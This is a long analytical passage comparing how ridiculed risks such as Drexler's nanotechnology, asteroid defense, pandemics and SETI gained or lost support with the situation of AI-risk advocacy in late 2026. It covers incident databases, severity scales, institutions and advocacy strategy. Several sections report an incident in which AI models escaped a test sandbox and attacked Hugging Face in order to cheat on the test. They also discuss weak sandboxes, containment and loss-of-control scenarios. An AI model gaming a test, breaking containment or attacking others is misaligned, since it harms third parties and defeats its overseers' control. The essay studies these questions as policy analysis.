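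Much of the dispute is about error rates. If each step fails with probability *e*, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, which most chemists would consider very good, a product that takes 100 steps comes out perfect about 37% of the time. A machine that takes a billion steps would make about a thousand mistakes even if only one step in a million failed. Drexler believed that his method could be as reliable as the switches in a computer, and that spare parts would make up for the remaining failures. He supported this with calculations and Smalley disputed it from his experience as a chemist, but neither had an experiment that settled the question.

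Smalley ended with ridicule, writing that Drexler lived in a "pretend world" where atoms went wherever a computer sent them. He described reading essays by 30 Houston schoolchildren, most of whom were deeply worried about nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." The children's fear explains why Smalley wanted to discredit the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false. Nanobot's *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003), a blog post from the same day, compared Smalley's tone to that of a professor scolding a student.

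### Where the money went

Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized about $3.7 billion over four years but set aside none of it for Drexler's factories. The Act did call for the National Research Council to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, but that phrase usually means molecules arranging themselves in a liquid, which is nearly the opposite of placing them by machine.

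Nanotechnology won official support, but Drexler, who had made it famous, was left out. The published debate came too late to affect the law, though Smalley's earlier attacks may have had some influence. So may the new nanotechnology industry, which was selling products such as stain-resistant trousers and did not want the public to associate them with the end of the world. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that legislators had voted for the money with Drexler's vision in mind rather than such products. Smalley told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field.

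In 2004 Drexler tried to separate his proposal from its most notorious image, a machine that copies itself in the wild. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argued that nobody needed to build such a machine. A nanofactory could be fixed in place and depend on prepared materials, so it could not run loose. They thought governments should prohibit free-living replicators, and that people should worry more about nations using nanofactories to make weapons. Drexler had been describing fixed factories since 1992, but the paper was still a substantial correction, though it did not bring him federal money.

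Drexler's plan may not have deserved much support. According to *The New Atlantis*, no critic had sustained a scientific case against it, but a request for a large engineering program needs more behind it than the lack of a refutation. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rates of such systems, and recommended funding experiments that could show whether the theory held. That was a fair verdict on both Drexler and Smalley. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, forecast that molecular assembly would be helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s. Most of the decade has passed and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Difficult chemistry explains that more easily than contempt in Washington does, since private investors were always free to pay for one.

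Ridicule probably made it harder to get the inexpensive experiments that would have distinguished between the two explanations. A young chemist who proposed one after 2003 risked sounding like a believer in nanobots, even if the experiment only tested how reliably an arm could place one molecule. People who laughed at the idea that grey goo could eat the world often felt they had also settled whether machines could do precise chemistry, which was a separate question.

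## Which of the things that helped those fields does AI risk have?

The histories of asteroid defense, pandemic preparedness, SETI and Drexler's nanotechnology suggest eight conditions that may help a ridiculed subject win lasting support. The table shows which of these conditions each field met and which ones AI risk met in late 2026.

| Condition | Asteroid defense | Pandemic preparedness | SETI | Drexler's assemblers | AI risk |
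|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past event to point to | Yes, the end of the dinosaurs | Yes, the flu of 1918 | No | No | Incidents, but no catastrophe |
| A calculable probability | Yes, roughly | Yes, very roughly | No | No | No |
| A public scale for alarms | Yes, from 1999 | Yes, but disputed in 2009 | Not in 1993 | No | Only proposals |
| A modest first request | Yes, six telescopes | No | Not in 1971, but later | No | Some requests are modest |
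| An official home | Yes | Yes | Until 1993 | No | Yes, but a weak one in the United States |
| A successful test of a remedy | Yes, in 2022 | Yes, vaccines | Not applicable | No | No |
| Respected outsiders who vouch for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| No rich opponent | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Industry kept its distance | No |

Four cases are too few to show which of the eight conditions matter, since eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways. SETI had eminent supporters, a program at NASA and no rich opponent, and it still lost its funding. In 1998 NASA promised Congress that it would search for asteroids, a year before astronomers adopted the Torino Scale and 24 years before the DART spacecraft hit its target, so neither can have led to that promise, though both may have helped the program last. Advocates of asteroid defense and pandemic preparedness could point to a past catastrophe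 before either field had much money. Advocates in the other two fields never could, and neither can people who warn about AI, because they are trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe.

### Incidents instead of a catastrophe

The nearest thing to a precedent is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out to cheat on a test. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that many people called it a "warning shot" and that observers saw it as the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario. The immediate damage was limited.

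Critics drew other lessons. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode dismisses most stories of this kind as marketing that plays down the human failures behind them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had not truly sealed this one. Human failures clearly contributed, but a poor barrier explains only how the models got out. People also need to know why the models then attacked somebody. When Booth wrote, the public did not know what instructions the models had received.

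The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk was easier to interpret than the July breach. An asteroid one kilometer wide has about 125,000 (50³) times the mass of one 20 meters wide, so at the same speed it would release 125,000 times the energy. Nobody has a comparable rule for scaling up from one break-in to a world that people no longer control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing company Apollo Research, does rank cases by severity and persistence. The July breach would rank low on both, since it did limited damage and lasted about a weekend.

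There have been many lesser failures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reports from a public database for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes a version with 1,498 incidents. Of these, malicious users account for 567, and failures and limitations of the AI systems account for 314.

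These records help researchers spot patterns, but they are nearly useless for estimating the chance of extinction. Suppose every incident had the same small chance *p* of turning into a global catastrophe. None of the 1,498 recorded incidents did, but that outcome is at least 5% likely for any *p* up to about 0.2%, because (1 − 0.002)¹⁴⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. With 500 incidents a year, a *p* of 0.2% would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe every year, so the record is compatible with both an intolerable risk and no risk. Most of the incidents also could never have become catastrophes, and future systems will differ from the ones that caused them.

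The records also depend on what companies choose to reveal. As *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, nuclear power, aviation and medicine have incident reporting, but it is not yet widespread in AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical incidents, but according to Booth, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the July breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version that legislators passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, among others.

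The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, sets its threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage and also covers loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires reports only of events outside structured testing. The models in the July incident were being tested, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that the bill did not apply.

### Scales without probabilities

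A Torino rating combines two quantities that astronomers can calculate, the probability of an impact and its energy. Most proposed scales for AI rate only the harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) does distinguish potential harm, which it calls a hazard, from actual harm, which ranges from an incident to a disaster. Under that scheme, a breach could be both a minor incident and a serious hazard.

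The top level of the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their 272 experts, as published by MIT FutureTech, covers everything from a million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity". COVID-19 killed more than 1.2 million people in the United States alone, so it would get the same score as human extinction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) spaces its six levels further apart. From the second level up, each level's upper limit is about 34, 55, 89, 144 and then 233 times the one below. These multipliers are successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. This leaves room at the top for events as large as a nuclear war between major powers. The spacing is a choice about which sizes are useful to distinguish, and it doesn't show how often events of any size will happen.

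*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale* proposes six colors, from white to purple, and is meant to cover risks with no known probability. When the probability is known, the color depends on how likely the event is within 100 years. For AI, it depends on how much prevention the risk requires, so the scale can't help an official decide how much prevention to fund. Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do With It* proposes something similar, and its writer had signed the open letter calling for a moratorium. Anyone can check an asteroid's rating against its orbit, but a rating for AI would rest on judgment, so opponents would probably treat one from a signatory as campaigning.

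Some researchers have started with the narrower problem of when a country should alert others. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) is, by its own account, the first work to test proposed thresholds against real incidents. It identifies gaps in the definitions, severity scales and data.

Estimates of the probability differ too much to fill the gap. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. Even people from the same circles disagree. Evan Hubinger's figure for extinction, if taken as 10% over a decade, comes to about 1% a year, while Buck Shlegeris's figure, for a broader set of disasters, is 20% in a single year, about 19 times higher. Plausible estimates of the lifetime risk from asteroids also differed by a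 factor of 20, but that was the full range rather than the difference between two people's estimates, and astronomers could narrow it with telescopes.

Some risks from AI may be easier to quantify than others. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates wherever modeling is possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation, and systematic qualitative analysis elsewhere. A regulator could then use figures for cyberattacks, for example, even if it had none for extinction.

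### Who vouches for it, and where it lives

Of the things that helped the other fields, AI risk comes closest to matching them in the involvement of respected outsiders. Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Its conclusions were cautious. Computer Weekly reports that it found that AI systems cannot yet create a loss-of-control scenario, and that there is too little evidence to determine when or how they might become able to.

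Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for believers and skeptics to work on the same document, but it also gives legislators no proposal to vote on. The Spaceguard report of 1992 gave Congress a price and a deadline, and even then NASA took six years to commit.

A second body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel described the same dilemma as Bengio's report, that governments which wait for clear evidence may act too late. Bengio co-chairs that panel and served on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He is an unusually well-qualified advocate, but his involvement in all three documents makes them less independent of one another than they look.

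AI risk has a weaker official home in the US than planetary defense does. The American center that tests AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NASA asked for nearly 14 times as much for planetary defense in 2023. In April the center's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politics or the industry shape the center's findings, while others think it could bring more money and prominence.

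In June a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee that the center had staff. Congress also created the White House pandemic office, which the Trump administration left almost unstaffed.

AI risk has nothing like the DART mission. Before DART reached its target, NASA announced how large a change in the asteroid's orbit would count as success. An AI company could declare in advance what its containment must withstand and let outsiders try to defeat it. But unlike asteroids, AI models become more capable, so a barrier that holds one model may not hold the next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that people should prepare for a world where even best practices aren't good enough.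 Containment also covers only part of the danger, which in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

### Where the comparison breaks down

No company profits from asteroids, but AI developers profit from the systems that may be dangerous. Their warnings are needed because they know the most about these systems, but are easy to distrust because of that commercial interest. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a "marketing stunt", but replied that many independent experts had confirmed the behavior of the AI agents involved in recent incidents.

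Hugging Face is a more persuasive witness than OpenAI because it reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. But a victim can't say what instructions the attacker's models had received. Astronomers also faced suspicion after Edward Teller's weapons designers took an interest in asteroids, but other astronomers could check the claims with their own telescopes. Bengio wants a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and scientists who are independent of the companies. These would give outsiders a similar way to check claims about AI.

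Advocates' larger requests would also cost far more than an asteroid survey. Spaceguard would have cost about $300 million over 25 years. If AI companies have $500 billion invested and a pause delays their returns by a year, the delay costs $25 billion at 5% interest. That is more than 80 times the cost of Spaceguard, not counting the useful discoveries a pause would delay. A pause could still be worth the money if the danger is large, but legislators would need to be much surer of the danger than they had to be about asteroids. They also have to consider rivals. Senators at a September 30 hearing disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

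On the other hand, waiting carried little risk with asteroids. If ridicule delayed the search by six years, the chance of a globally destructive impact in that time was about 1 in 80,000. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's odds would think a six-year delay in addressing AI risk extremely dangerous.

The chance of an impact also stays the same whatever people believe about it, whereas the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do. A warning could lower that risk by making them more careful, or raise it by convincing them that the technology is too powerful to leave to somebody else.

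### What advocates could do differently

One strategy is to use modest, technical language and ask for things that make sense even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. The paper about the office-cleaning robot won respect among researchers this way. Something similar may be happening in the Senate, where members of both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The September 30 hearing was about attacks by AI agents, and its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed that developers pay for the damage their systems do: "if you break it, you pay for it". Two weeks earlier, a president of his own party had called the danger a hoax. However, Hawley had also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*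 (2026).

Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. A firm worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion in damage, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Bengio therefore wants governments to license the most advanced systems before anyone uses them, and to require insurance.

The main objection to restrained language is that it makes people doubt the speaker. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger reported the possibility of human extinction like "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project buried the same possibility under dry qualifications. Most people who believed such odds, he writes, would be out of their minds with fear. Listeners may well judge sincerity this way, though the test is unfair, since surgeons also discuss death calmly.

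Advocates could also form coalitions with people who object to AI's present harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the public can worry about both, and far more voters in November cared about data centers than about extinction. But the potential allies may not be interested. Paris Marx, the left-wing technology critic whose audience laughed at Wennerberg's question, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. The two groups also want different things. Forcing a data center into the next county is a win for the residents who opposed it, but it does almost nothing for someone who fears extinction.

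Landau-Taylor (2025), in the *Palladium* magazine essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, adds that such allies tend to take over the vocabulary. People who feared extinction first called their subject "AI safety". When others began using that name for smaller concerns, they switched to "AI alignment", but the same thing happened again. Yudkowsky then tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which couldn't be used for smaller concerns, but hardly anyone adopted it.

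Another option is to keep some distance from the rationalists and effective altruists, as reports by government-nominated scientists already do. Advocates may also have less to defend than they once did. Landau-Taylor says that by about 2017 the rationalists had given up the idea that mental training would make them exceptionally competent, and that effective altruists stopped presenting themselves as morally superior after Sam Bankman-Fried, their second-largest donor, was arrested for fraud in 2022. But keeping a distance can look like hiding a connection, because the same donors still pay for much of the work. In the foot-powder experiments, a financial conflict of interest did far more damage than a degree from a poor university. If that applies here, advocates should worry less about Yudkowsky's fan fiction and be more open about who funds them.

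Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose to be blunt. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion without qualification, and they want governments everywhere to stop the development of superintelligence. Nobody is likely to accuse them of understating the risk, and Wennerberg says the same of the protest group Stop AI, some of whose members police arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. But near-certainty is much harder to defend than a 5% or 10% chance, which would already justify a good deal of caution. A reader who finds one weak step in the argument for certain doom may reject the rest too.

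Landau-Taylor thinks warnings of either kind have backfired, because they persuade people that superintelligence is possible and enormously powerful. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015, and within months they had helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says he asked two leading rationalists in 2013 whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and both admitted it might. This history is a serious embarrassment for the movement, but it is harder to know how much difference the warnings made, since neural networks had started winning contests in 2012 and would have attracted investors anyway.

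He also predicted that if advocates convinced the American government, it would develop AI for military use instead of stopping it. The government has not taken over AI research since he wrote that in January 2025. But according to ABC News, President Trump now prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and has set up a Super Intelligence Force, and the White House promises continued American leadership in the technology. Trump appears to have accepted the advocates' claims about AI's power and rejected their warnings about its danger.

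Landau-Taylor proposes improving institutions in general, including by hiring officials who understand the fields they regulate. He doubts that slowing AI down would help, because he expects American government to keep getting worse in the meantime. Advocates of slowing AI down could still adopt his proposal, and the testing center without a permanent director would be an obvious place to start.
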